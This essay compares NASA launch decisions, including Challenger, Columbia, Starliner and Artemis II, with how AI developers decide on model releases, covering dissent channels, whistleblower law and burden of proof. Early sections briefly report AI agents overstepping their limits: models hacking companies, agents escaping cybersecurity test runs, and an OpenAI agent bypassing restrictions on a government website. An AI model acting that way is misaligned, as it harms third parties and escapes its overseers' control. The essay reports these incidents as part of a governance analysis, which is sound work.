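This difference weakens the evidence from any test that a model passes, so a developer needs more than good scores before release. It is also a reason to release in stages, because carefully monitoring a small group of real users can reveal behaviour that a model does not show in tests.

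### What counts as a failure

Engineers could simply define failure of the booster joint as hot gas getting past the seals. NASA recovered the boosters after nearly every flight, and inspectors opened the joints to check for damage. Harm from an AI model may appear months after release, in someone else's systems, and a person may have contributed to it. It is often hard to say whether the model failed at all, for example when it helped a user who lied about what they wanted.

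Some failures go unnoticed. According to Millar, Google announced in September that its Gemini models had hacked three companies in May. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three escapes, and that two of the affected companies did not know about the intrusions until Anthropic told them. This review was the closest equivalent to opening the booster joints for inspection after a shuttle flight.

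OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. That is a reasonable way to decide which risks need the most attention, but it would be a poor way to judge whether a release went well. None of these break-ins came near the threshold, and every shuttle flight with eroded O-rings would also have counted as a success by that standard.

Developers will therefore find it harder than NASA to define what is safe with a simple limit, such as a minimum launch temperature. They can still set limits on things they can observe. For instance, a developer could commit to stopping if a model gets around a security control even once, whether or not it does any damage.

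### Who bears the risk

Challenger's crew had volunteered for a dangerous job, although nobody told them about the argument over the O-rings. A model's mistakes might harm many people who have never used it. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests, nor had the Australian government agreed to let one of OpenAI's agents bypass restrictions on its Medicare statistics website in June 2026. According to TechSpot, the government learned of the bypass only in September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records.

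Launch ranges treat people on the ground differently from a crew. An Air Force officer was ready to destroy any rocket that strayed towards populated areas, and blew up Challenger's two boosters after the shuttle broke apart. By the same reasoning, a developer should accept less risk to the public than NASA accepted for its astronauts. Members of the public cannot each consent to the risk, which is also a reason not to let the company that profits from the release decide alone.

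### The cost of waiting

The public also benefits from new models, so delaying a release can do harm. In its October policy paper, OpenAI argues that the world is in a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can help people find and fix security flaws before attackers have equally capable tools. If so, keeping a strong model from defenders could leave them exposed. But this is mainly a reason to give trusted defenders early access, which a staged release allows without making the model available to everyone.

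Strict safeguards also take a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much as the work it monitors, and eWeek expects longer release cycles as a result.

Competition is a more serious difference. If NASA had waited on 28 January, nobody else would have launched Challenger's crew. If an AI developer waits, a rival may release a similar model that exposes the public to much the same danger. Bhardwaj writes in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* that the largest AI companies are "hostages of one another" because one company's recklessness can push the others to follow. According to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), the clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards after a rival's release reflects the same pressure.

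A company has less reason to hold back a model when competitors already offer the same capability. Their releases don't justify relaxing controls during training, though, because the company's own model could still break into someone's systems. The risk of such an accident adds to whatever risk the competitors have created.

Developers also seem more able to wait than this argument suggests. In September, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). In August, after OpenAI's first pause, Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent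 hacks*, 2026).

These pauses were temporary, and each company chose its own terms. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, told Axios that keeping people in charge would take more than "a unilateral temporary pause". A rule for every developer would largely remove the fear of falling behind rivals, but only if governments could enforce it in every country that builds such models.

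## Dissent: do objections reach the person who decides?

An objection to a launch can fail because the objector cannot reach anyone who could stop it, because the objector can reach such a person but does not speak up, or because the person in charge hears the objection and goes ahead. All three happened before the Challenger launch. Ebeling thought Thiokol should stop shipping motors, but he told only colleagues who could not act on it. Boisjoly had Marshall's managers on the line and said nothing at the end of the call. Aldrich heard Rockwell's worry about the ice and launched anyway.

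The remedy depends on why dissent has no effect. A new reporting channel will not help people who think speaking up is pointless, nor will a friendlier culture help if the manager has already considered the objection and disagrees.

### Why nobody answered in 1986

At the end of the teleconference, Reinartz asked the 34 people at three sites whether anyone disagreed, but he didn't ask anyone by name. Hardy later testified that anyone who wanted to make a point "was in no way restrained from doing so". No rule stopped a Thiokol engineer from objecting, but he would have been contradicting his own vice president in front of a major customer, minutes after four managers had overruled him.

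Boisjoly gave a different reason. "I had my say," he told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. He had made his case to the managers who spoke for Thiokol, and he thought they were entitled to decide. But NASA still had to decide too, and its managers believed nobody still objected because they had not heard the argument continue while Thiokol's line was muted.

If Reinartz had called the roll, Boisjoly and Thompson would have had to say yes or no. Hardy testified that he would not have accepted the new recommendation if he had known they opposed it, so two clear answers of "no" might well have blocked it.

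A launch poll would have brought out the engineers' objections only if they had been on the list. A poll normally takes one answer for each area, and for the boosters the answer would have come from Kilminster or Mulloy, who both supported launching. Timing matters too. The poll NASA took after crosswinds postponed the launch the day before turned up no concern about the boosters, but Thiokol's engineers had not yet met to discuss the cold. A poll can also produce a vague answer, like the one Rockwell's managers gave on the morning of the launch. And it would not have given the engineers any new data, so Mulloy could have heard every "no" and still thought their argument weak.

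### NASA's formal dissent

NASA staff can now object without having to speak up at the end of a meeting. Under NASA's requirements for managing space flight programmes, a team member assessing a decision can agree, disagree but fully support the decision, or disagree and raise a Formal Dissent. The disagreement can be about anything from safety to accounting.

NASA is fairly strict about what counts as a formal dissent. *Dissenting Opinion Process*, an older set of NASA training slides, gives examples of remarks that do not qualify, such as "The other alternative is better." The objector must have a sound rationale, think the matter important enough for higher management to review, and specifically ask for the dissent procedure.

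The dissenter and the other side then write a joint document setting out the facts they agree on, each position with its reasons and consequences, and each side's recommendations. A representative of each view has to approve it. The document goes to the next level of management, and the level above that is notified. In an urgent case, the two sides can argue their positions orally and do the paperwork afterwards. Management must give the dissenter its decision in writing and keep it in the programme's records. A dissenter who still disagrees can appeal through higher levels of management, as far as the Administrator.

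In a memo, NASA (2020) dropped the term "dissenting opinion" because the term implied that a dissent could rest on something other than data. The memo also required each centre to keep a list of its dissents and their status, and allowed centre directors to send urgent ones up faster. NASA's leaders rejected a proposal from some staff to let each centre settle dissents itself, because individuals would have lost the right to take a dissent higher.

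In 1986 Marshall did informally what that proposal would have allowed when Reinartz decided on his own not to tell Level II. Under today's procedure, a formal dissent from Powers, the Marshall specialist whose worries went no further than his superiors, would have gone to Aldrich, with notice to Moore, whatever Reinartz thought of it. Aldrich would also have had a document, approved by both sides, showing who still disagreed and why, which a telephone call from Reinartz could not have given him.

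An obvious weakness of the procedure is that somebody has to start it. The emphasis on data could also discourage the people NASA most needs to hear from. Boisjoly had photographs of soot and Thompson's tests of cold rubber, which would probably have counted as a sound rationale, but he could not quantify the danger. An engineer who is worried because nobody has tested something will usually have even less evidence.

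### Starliner's launch

NASA had had a written dissent procedure for well over a decade when it tested Starliner, Boeing's capsule for taking astronauts to the International Space Station. Starliner launched on 5 June 2024 with astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams for a planned flight of eight to 14 days, but they came home nine months later in a SpaceX capsule. NASA published its investigation on 19 February 2026, in a report that is 311 pages long according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026).

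Ten of Starliner's small manoeuvring thrusters failed on its first uncrewed test flight in 2019, after a clock error made them fire far too much, and three more failed on the second in 2022. Tests before the 2019 flight had already shown that the thrusters might get hotter than the limits Boeing had qualified them for. NASA accepted that risk for the crewed flight "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues", according to the report, as quoted in The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026).

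Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's Administrator in December 2025, told staff in *Message from Jared Isaacman* (2026) that the case for flying Starliner had been inadequate. He said people were tired and under pressure after more than 30 scheduled launch attempts, and that witnesses routinely believed the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. He did not describe managers silencing engineers before the launch, but people who believe their manager needs a launch to succeed have a good reason to keep their doubts to themselves.

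As Starliner approached the station, five thrusters failed, and the capsule could no longer move forward or fully control which way it pointed. The crew and ground controllers recovered four of the thrusters and docked. Investigators thought docking was the right decision, because backing away could have made the thruster problems worse.

### Bringing the crew home

NASA and Boeing then spent the summer arguing about whether Wilmore and Williams should return in Starliner. The investigators interviewed 66 people, from line engineers to senior managers, and many of them thought NASA's Commercial Crew Program and Boeing had made up their minds early. *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) reproduces the main passage on dissent. One interviewee recalled people saying, "Why bother? He's driving in one direction and that's what he wants." Another compared opposing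 the leaders to "pushing a rock uphill". The technical authorities, who are supposed to be independent of the programme manager, felt that managers undervalued or ignored their advice, and more data was analysed before the final decision only after intervention from outside the programme.

Some obstacles were more mundane. The mission management team published no agenda for its meetings, so people felt they had to attend every one in case it decided the crew's return. One official, quoted by Reuters reporter Joey Roulette, said, "There wasn't a clear path for conflict resolution between the teams." According to Compliance Podcast Network's *The Starliner, Culture and Compliance*, some people heard that their questions were "too detailed" or "out of scope", and nobody made sure that the concerns behind them were answered. SpaceQ (2026) lists a finding that programme staff felt overwhelmed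 by outside input, while NASA teams elsewhere felt excluded.

Interviewees gave these accounts from memory months after the event, and the report quotes the most striking ones. It also found that crew safety was "the primary focus of discussion" throughout the mission. But the complaints came from several parts of NASA, and several interviewees mentioned the bad behaviour in meetings without being asked about it.

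NASA officials were aware in August 2024 of the danger that people would stay silent about their concerns. The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024) reports that Russ DeLoach, the agency's safety chief, said that month that he was very focused on "combating organizational silence". When reporters asked about rumours of formal dissents, officials replied that there was no consensus yet about what to do, so there was nothing to dissent from.

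That answer shows a gap in the procedure. A formal dissent has to contest a decision, but for most of the summer NASA had not made one. Managers had only made clear what they expected the decision to be. Staff who found this discouraging had no document to contest, and they might have given up by the time there was one.

Even so, the objections reached the people who decided. Ken Bowersox, who headed NASA's space operations, said that so many people had raised concerns that the programme's control board could not reach a clear decision (quoted in a pilots' forum thread, *Boeing Starliner*). The question then went to an agency-level flight readiness review, where, according to NASA (2024), people present formal dissents and leaders reconcile them. On 24 August the leaders decided, unanimously by their own account, to bring Starliner back without its crew.

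Steve Stich, the programme's manager, said afterwards that it had not been "a yelling screaming kind of meeting". But an official told the investigators, "There was yelling in meetings." Both may be right, because Stich was talking about the debates that led to the final decision, and the investigators found that discussions improved late in the mission, after Boeing changed some of its key people.

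Starliner landed on target on 7 September, and officials said that a crew would have been safe aboard. One thruster on the crew capsule had failed on the way down, but its backup worked. According to the report, any crew would have died if the backup had failed too. The failed thruster was of a different design from the ones people had argued about all summer, so its failure does not prove the objectors' analysis right, but it supports their more general view that nobody understood the spacecraft well enough to put people in it.

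The objectors also had advantages that Thiokol's engineers lacked. The astronauts were safe on the station, another spacecraft could fetch them, and the argument could go on for 11 weeks instead of one evening.

### The late mishap declaration

NASA's most serious category of accident, a Type A mishap, covers damage of $2 million or more, the loss of a crewed spacecraft, or an unexpected departure from controlled flight. Starliner's approach to the station seemed to qualify, and Isaacman put the cost at about 100 times the threshold, but NASA did not declare a mishap at the time. Isaacman wrote that concern for the programme's reputation influenced that decision, and that the programme at first investigated itself. An independent team started work only in February 2025, and NASA declared the mishap a year later, 20 months after the flight began.

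The label affected who was in charge, because a declaration would have given NASA's safety office responsibility for the investigation. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel concluded that without one, it was unclear for far too long who owned the risk and who had the authority to decide. Clark (2025) reports in *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* that the panel wants NASA to make such declarations mandatory after any event that affects crew or spacecraft safety.

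An engineer can hardly take an objection to the decision-maker without knowing who that is. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the panel, thought that an early declaration would have "dramatically improved" communication about this. He may be too optimistic, since a declaration would not have changed what the programme's managers wanted, but it would have stopped them from defining the problem.

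### Channels inside AI companies

The internal channels that AI developers have publicly described are mostly for reporting broken rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets any employee report a possible violation of it, and the company promises to investigate. Employees can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with limits for sensitive information.

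Suppose an OpenAI engineer thinks a week of testing was too short for a new model, but everyone followed the framework, so there is no violation to report. The engineer can write to the Safety Advisory Group or the chief executive, but the framework doesn't require the chief executive to read or answer the objection before deciding whether to release the model.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came somewhat closer. Staff could anonymously report non-compliance to the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people deciding on releases, and a report about that officer's own conduct could go to the board. The policy also said the two would probably seek feedback from inside and outside the company before deciding high-stakes questions. A person with doubts might have reached both of them in time, but only if the two asked for feedback.

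Neither arrangement helps much if people are afraid to use it. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing equity they had already earned unless they signed agreements never to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the practice and released former employees from the agreements. The following month, The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* covered an open letter in which former employees said that AI companies had retaliated against people who raised safety concerns. Anthropic promised in its policy not to use non-disparagement terms in a way that would discourage people from raising such concerns publicly.

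These terms mostly affect what people can say after they leave. A former employee can warn the public or a regulator, and the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 got a lot of attention. But someone who has resigned is no longer present when the company decides on its next model.

### What the law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that their company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, they can report it to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to someone inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. Developers may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to silence them.

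Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share the reports and the company's responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter.

The channel reaches the people who decide, but possibly too late. Outside testers often get a model only a week or two before its release. If a safety researcher reported a problem during that time and the company shared reports only as often as the law requires, the directors might read about it two months after the public got the model. Anonymity protects the researcher, but it also prevents the chief executive from questioning the objector about the evidence, and may make the objection easier to dismiss. On a small team, colleagues could probably guess who wrote it anyway.

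The AI Act extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the act. The directive protects more people than SB 53 does, including contractors, job applicants and former staff. If an employer harms someone who has made a report, the employer must prove that it acted for another reason. Companies with at least 50 workers need an internal channel and must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Workers can also go straight to the authorities.

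Three months is reasonable for investigating misconduct, but a developer may release several models in that time. Under both laws, the reporter must generally point to a breach or a grave danger. On the evening of 27 January 1986, Boisjoly could not have shown that anyone had broken a rule. His objection was a professional disagreement: he thought the evidence did not support a launch. Whistleblower law is a clumsy way to settle such disagreements, because it is much better at protecting people who object than at getting their objections to the person who decides.

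### Open letters

*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, is the largest recent statement by AI developers' staff. It warns that AI may soon speed up its own development beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The published version lists 1,171 employees, and the blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 a day after publication.

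The letter was not dissent, even though many employees signed it, because company leaders signed it too. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported, along with Jared Kaplan, who had been the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to thezvi, both companies endorsed the letter. Amodei and Kaplan had been the two people who decided on Anthropic's releases, so they did not need a letter to reach the decision-makers there.

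The signatories were addressing a different problem, which is that a company's leaders may share their staff's worries and still feel unable to wait. They named no model in the letter and asked nobody to hold back a release. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI developer Thinking Machines, came closest to asking for that in a comment beside his signature, saying he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

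Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter to their own leaders, "We Will Not Be Divided". It urged them to keep refusing the Pentagon's demands to use the companies' models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The signatories made a specific demand of the people who could act on it. But the demand was about how customers may use models, and a letter like this works because hundreds of people can understand and support a simple demand. An objection to a release is more likely to be about a particular test that only a few people understand.

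### Should an objector be able to stop a release?

If any employee could block a release, no objection could get lost, but hardly any models would be released. Suppose 200 people review a model that is safe enough to release, and each independently has a 1 in 100 chance of wrongly objecting. The probability that at least one objects is 87 per cent.

Giving reviewers a veto could even make them less candid. A reviewer with a moderate doubt might keep quiet because mentioning it would stop months of colleagues' work, and managers would have a strong reason to choose reviewers who rarely object.

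Boisjoly told the Commission that he would never deny managers the right to "take the input of an engineer and then make a decision", so he was not asking for a veto. McDonald went somewhat further. He had said that the launch temperature should be an engineering decision, but he expected Thiokol's vice president of engineering to make it, not each engineer separately.

Much of what happened that night was still wrong by Boisjoly's principle. Thiokol's managers heard their engineers and overruled them, which he accepted. But NASA's managers could not weigh the engineers' continuing objection because nobody had told them about it.

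NASA's procedure gives an objector the right to an answer from someone higher up but not a veto, which is about as much power as Boisjoly wanted. An AI developer could copy it without much trouble. Any employee who had worked on a model or its evaluation could file a signed objection before the release decision, and the Safety Advisory Group or its equivalent would have to attach it, unedited, to its recommendation. The chief executive would answer it in writing before the release, with a copy to the board. To avoid the problem Starliner's engineers had, staff should be able to file as soon as the company sets a target date, without waiting for a formal decision.

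Most objections to a release would probably fail, many of them rightly. NASA listened to critics of the Artemis II heat shield and flew the crew anyway. But if the chief executive had to answer objections in writing, he or she would at least have to give a reason, and the board could see before the release if that reason was that nobody had proved the model dangerous.

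## Burden of proof: must someone show it is safe or show it is dangerous?

An objection can reach the person who decides and still fail because that person asks for proof of danger instead of proof of safety. In a launch review, the people who want to fly normally have to show that the vehicle is ready, and if they can't, it stays on the ground. When the evidence is weak, whoever has the burden of proof loses. The evidence about cold O-rings was very weak the night before the Challenger launch, so it mattered a great deal which side had that burden.

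### How Thiokol came to argue the wrong side

Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that his company had always had to defend its readiness to fly when it dealt with Marshall. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Lund realised only days later that "the roles kind of switched", and thought he should have noticed at the time.

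Boisjoly had the same impression. He quoted a colleague who said the engineers had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that it was unsafe to launch.

Lund originally wanted to wait because "we just don't know how much further we can go" below 53 degrees, though he did not think the damage on the coldest earlier flight had been a major concern in itself. This uncertainty was reason enough to wait under the normal burden, which required Thiokol to show that the motor was ready, but it could not help Thiokol show that the motor would fail. By Lund's account, Marshall rejected his reasoning and asked Thiokol to consider its own explanation of how the joint worked.

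Feynman saw that the engineers had been trying to prove something that could not be proved. He asked Boisjoly whether he had been looking for proof that the seal would fail, and Boisjoly said yes. Feynman replied that Boisjoly could not have found it, "because five of them didn't". Challenger's boosters had six field joints and only one leaked, so anyone who claimed to have proved that they would all fail would have been wrong about the other five. Even a perfect analysis could only have produced a probability. Statisticians later put the risk of catastrophe at 13 per cent or more. By that estimate the shuttle would probably survive, but it was still a terrible risk to take to avoid a short delay.

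It is less clear that NASA imposed the reversal of the burden of proof. Hardy said during the call that he would not launch over Thiokol's objection, so Thiokol could have stopped the launch by repeating that it did not know. Lund called the reversal "the mode we got ourselves into". The formal rule never changed. Marshall's managers attacked Thiokol's reasoning, Thiokol tried to answer them point by point, and nobody went back to the original question of what evidence showed that the joint would seal at a temperature in the twenties. Mulloy knew of no test of the putty and O-ring together below 40 degrees.

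### One set of results, two decisions

An example shows how much the burden of proof can matter. Suppose engineers test a seal ten times in the cold, and it fails once. Everyone agrees that a failure rate above 1 in 100 is unacceptable, and that a claim counts as proved only if results this favourable to it would occur less than 5 per cent of the time if it were false.

Suppose first that the objectors must prove that the failure rate is above 1 in 100. A seal with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 100 would fail at least once in ten tests about 10 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 0.096). The one failure could therefore be bad luck, so the objectors have not proved their case and the launch goes ahead.

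Now suppose that the people who want to launch must prove that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. They cannot come close, because even a seal that failed 30 per cent of the time would have about a 15 per cent chance of failing at most once in ten tests (0.7¹⁰ + 10 × 0.3 × 0.7⁹ = 0.149). They have not proved their case either, so the launch is postponed.

Both rules use the same data, limit and standard of proof. The first rule allows the launch even though the observed failure rate is ten times the limit. The second would block it even if all ten tests had succeeded, because it requires 299 successes in a row.

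The burden of proof matters less when there is more evidence. Five failures in ten tests would stop a launch wherever the burden lies, and two failures in a thousand would allow it. When the evidence is weak, choosing who must prove their case means choosing which mistake to risk. Waiting unnecessarily in January 1986 would have delayed NASA and cost it some money, while launching wrongly killed seven people. When one mistake is so much worse than the other, the people who want to launch should have to show that it is safe.

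### Columbia's engineers and the missing images

NASA's engineers faced the same reversal of the burden of proof in 2003, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. The day after Columbia's launch, film showed a large piece of debris hitting the left wing, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. The US military could photograph the shuttle in orbit, and people at NASA and its contractor tried three times to get such images, according to the board's account, which Spaceflight Now reprinted.

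On 17 January, Bob Page, who chaired the group that reviewed the launch film, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy, for images. Four days later, Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance, asked Lambert Austin, a NASA manager at Johnson, what it would take to get them. The same day, Rodney Rocha, who co-led the Debris Assessment Team analysing the strike, emailed a request to his own engineering managers with the whole team's support.

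On the morning of 22 January, after a call from Hale, US Strategic Command began looking for suitable cameras. NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, had asked several managers whether there was a "requirement" for images, and they knew of none. She did not ask the Debris Assessment Team. A manager at United Space Alliance told Pam Madera, the team's other leader, that NASA would seek images only if there was a "mandatory need". Most of the team members shrugged when the board later asked them what that meant.

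To show that they needed images, the engineers had to know how bad the damage was, which they could not find out without images. They instead used Crater, a program that estimated how deeply debris would cut into the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Crater was designed for pieces of about three cubic inches, and the foam was about 400 times larger. The program predicted a hole deeper than the thickness of the tiles. The team discounted this result because Crater had overestimated damage in tests with small debris and did not account for the tiles' stronger lower layer. They concluded that their analysis did not show a danger to the flight, but stressed how uncertain the analysis was.

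When the result reached Ham on 24 January, she treated the failure to find danger as evidence of safety. Don McCormack told her that the analysis "does not indicate that there is potential for a burn-through", but he also mentioned a lot of uncertainty about the debris. "No burn through, means no catastrophic damage," Ham said, and asked whether the damage would just mean replacing a tile. Nobody at the meeting asked a technical question about the analysis.

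Ham had also said that NASA could do nothing about any damage. If true, that would have been a good reason not to look for it, but nobody had established that it was true. The board later concluded that NASA might have been able to rescue the crew with another shuttle, Atlantis.

Taking the images would have meant turning the shuttle and interrupting some experiments. A request for information that disrupts so little should need much less justification than a demand to stop a flight. Similarly, an AI developer's testers should not have to show that a model is dangerous to get another week with it, because they want the time to find out whether it is.

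The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced the reversed burden of proof in both the Challenger and Columbia accidents to earlier readiness reviews that had accepted O-ring erosion and foam strikes. After those reviews, anyone with concerns had to overturn an official finding, while managers could rely on it without having to defend it again.

### NASA's case for flying Artemis II

Artemis II is a harder case because NASA did argue that the flight would be safe, and experts disagreed about whether the argument was good enough. The mission took four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026 in a capsule called Orion. Orion's heat shield is made of blocks of Avcoat, a material that should char and wear away gradually during re-entry. On Artemis I, an uncrewed test flight in 2022, the Avcoat cracked and chunks broke off in more than 100 places.

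The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024) recommended that NASA gain a good understanding of what caused the heat shield damage on Artemis I before launching a crew. NASA agreed, although its senior leaders acknowledged that they might not find a definitive cause. The auditors also warned that changing the re-entry path could worsen the damage or create new problems.

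In December 2024 NASA decided to fly with the heat shield already on the capsule. Berger (2026) describes its reasons in *Is Orion’s heat shield really safe?*. Engineers had concluded that gas formed inside the hot Avcoat and cracked it because the material was not permeable enough to let the gas escape. Wattles (2026) reports in *NASA is about to send people to the moon in a spacecraft* that the roughly 6 per cent of the Artemis I shield that was permeable did not crack, which supports this explanation.

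Artemis I dipped into the atmosphere, rose again and then made its final descent. NASA planned a steeper return for Artemis II, which would shorten the heating from 14 minutes to 8 but make it somewhat more intense for a couple of those minutes.

NASA's engineers also tested what would happen if they were wrong about the heat shield. They exposed the composite structure beneath the Avcoat to intense heat for up to ten minutes, longer than the heating would last on re-entry. They concluded that even if large pieces of the shield came away, the capsule would hold together and the crew would survive. In 1986 Thiokol's managers also relied on a backup O-ring, but they had never tested a full joint in such cold.

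### Camarda's objection and the January review

Charles Camarda, a former astronaut who had worked on heat shields at NASA for two decades, thought the agency still did not understand the failure. His *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* (Camarda, 2026) criticised NASA's main computer model, which was meant to indicate when Avcoat would start to crack but could not predict how a crack would grow until a chunk broke off. Engineers had calibrated the model on samples four to six inches across, while the real shield was 16.5 feet wide. Camarda compared the model to Crater, and to a Thiokol model of O-ring damage that did not include the movement of the joint.

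He also cited a chart from NASA's safety engineers showing that 40 to 45 per cent of the medium and large chunks had come off during the first period of heating, before the capsule rose again. He therefore thought a new path "would do little to prevent spallation", the engineers' term for chunks breaking off. The new shield also had no permeable areas, so he expected it to be more prone to damage than the old one.

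Danny Olivas, another former astronaut, had followed NASA's investigation closely and had doubts of his own. He agreed that the model could not predict how cracks would grow, but he told Wattles that its predictions matched laboratory tests and that it had correctly reproduced the conditions in which the Artemis I shield cracked. Steve Scotti, a NASA researcher who had advised the investigation, did not think the crew was in danger but called the risk moderate, not low.

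According to Scientific American, Camarda also objected that NASA had not tried the new path on an uncrewed flight first. That would have been the most direct test, but it would have used up a Moon rocket, whereas photographing Columbia's wing would have taken few resources. NASA considered such a flight and decided against it. It also considered using the next Orion capsule, which had permeable Avcoat, but managers thought swapping the capsules would need too many modifications.

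On 8 January 2026, NASA's new Administrator, Isaacman, had Camarda and Olivas meet with the heat shield team for more than three hours, and invited two reporters. Isaacman said at the start that he accepted the decision to fly Artemis II. Olivas left convinced, but Camarda did not. He complained that he had been given one day to read hundreds of pages and no chance to present his own case. Berger, who was in the room, thought Camarda had softened by the end. Camarda denied it, according to Behind the Black's *Former astronaut once again blasts NASA decision to fly Artemis-2 manned*.

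NASA's engineers had spent two years building a case for flying, so they had accepted the normal burden of proof. By the January meeting, though, NASA had already decided to fly, and the burden was on Camarda to overturn that decision. NASA had to settle the question at some point and could not reopen it for every critic. But Isaacman would have learned more about the weak points in NASA's argument if he had heard Camarda's case before making up his mind.

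### What the safe return proved

Artemis II splashed down on 10 April. After the first inspections, NASA (2026) reported that the heat shield had lost far less char than on Artemis I, in both the number and size of pieces. *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that NASA had counted nine damaged spots by October, compared with 103 on the earlier flight. That month, NASA (2026) announced that further analysis had confirmed that the shield performed as expected.

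A crew's survival is weak evidence about how dangerous the flight was. If a critic put the risk of losing the crew at 1 in 10 and a NASA manager put it at 1 in 100, the critic would expect a safe return 90 per cent of the time and the manager 99 per cent. Someone who thought before the flight that the two were equally likely to be right should still give the critic a 48 per cent chance of being right after the crew returned safely.

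The number of damaged spots is better evidence, because the two sides had predicted different results. Before re-entry, Howard Hu, Orion's programme manager, said in National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* that he expected some char loss, but less than on Artemis I. Camarda had expected the new path to make little difference. Hu was right, even though the new shield was less permeable than the old one. This supports NASA's explanation of the damage over Camarda's.

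One good flight does not show that NASA knew how large the risk was, since Artemis I would also have brought a crew home safely despite the damage to its heat shield. It also does not answer Camarda's broader complaint that nobody could predict how far such damage might go.

It is fairer to judge the decision by what NASA knew at the time. By that standard, NASA's case was much stronger than Thiokol's in 1986. It had a cause that explained which parts of the shield had cracked, and it had tested the structure that would have to protect the crew if the shield failed. It is also making the next shield permeable rather than treating the good result as a reason to keep the old material.

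### AI thresholds when the tests are inconclusive

AI developers' policies often shift the burden of proof from showing danger to showing safety. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, someone must first find that a model is dangerous enough to reach the High threshold, where special safeguards are required. Staff must then show that those safeguards are adequate. The difficult case is a model whose tests are inconclusive. If the developer treats it as harmless until someone proves otherwise, the model will pass after a hurried week of testing that finds nothing. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team for Columbia's final flight, made the same mistake when she took a failure to find danger as evidence of safety.

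A developer can instead treat a model as dangerous until tests rule that out. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy required stricter protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model but could not do so for Opus 4, though it had not determined whether Opus 4 had this ability. It therefore applied the stricter protections, which included filters to block help with such weapons and better security against theft of the model's weights. Two months later, OpenAI similarly treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology, without definitive evidence that it had crossed that threshold.

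This is close to what Thiokol's engineers wanted, which was for uncertainty to be enough reason for caution. But Anthropic's decision was much easier, because it released Opus 4 on the day it announced the protections. The precaution affected how it released the model and did not delay it. By contrast, Mulloy feared that a 53-degree limit could keep the shuttle on the ground until spring. A precautionary rule is really tested only when following it means holding back a model that the company badly wants to release.

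Anthropic has since acted on a forecast. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, which applies if the company either observes or expects that acceleration. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. It did not base this on what it had observed from its current models.

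Acting on a forecast gives a company time to prepare safeguards before it needs them. But outsiders can hardly check a company's expectations, so a company that did not want to meet a threshold could forecast slower progress.

### When a rival has already released

OpenAI's clause on rival releases changes what the company has to prove. Normally it must show that its safeguards keep the risk of severe harm low enough. Once a less careful rival has released a similar model, OpenAI only has to show that relaxing its own safeguards would not add much to the overall risk, which is often much easier.

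Suppose a rival's model creates a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophe over the next year, and releasing OpenAI's model with weaker safeguards would add half a percentage point. OpenAI might never have accepted that added risk of 1 in 200 if it had been the first to release, but the addition looks small next to 5 per cent. A third developer, and then a fourth, could make the same argument.

The case for the clause is reasonable when the danger comes from malicious users. They can choose whichever model has the weakest safeguards, so strict rules at one company may inconvenience honest customers without stopping many attackers. The case is much weaker for a model that might cause harm on its own, because a rival's unsafe model does not make OpenAI's any safer.

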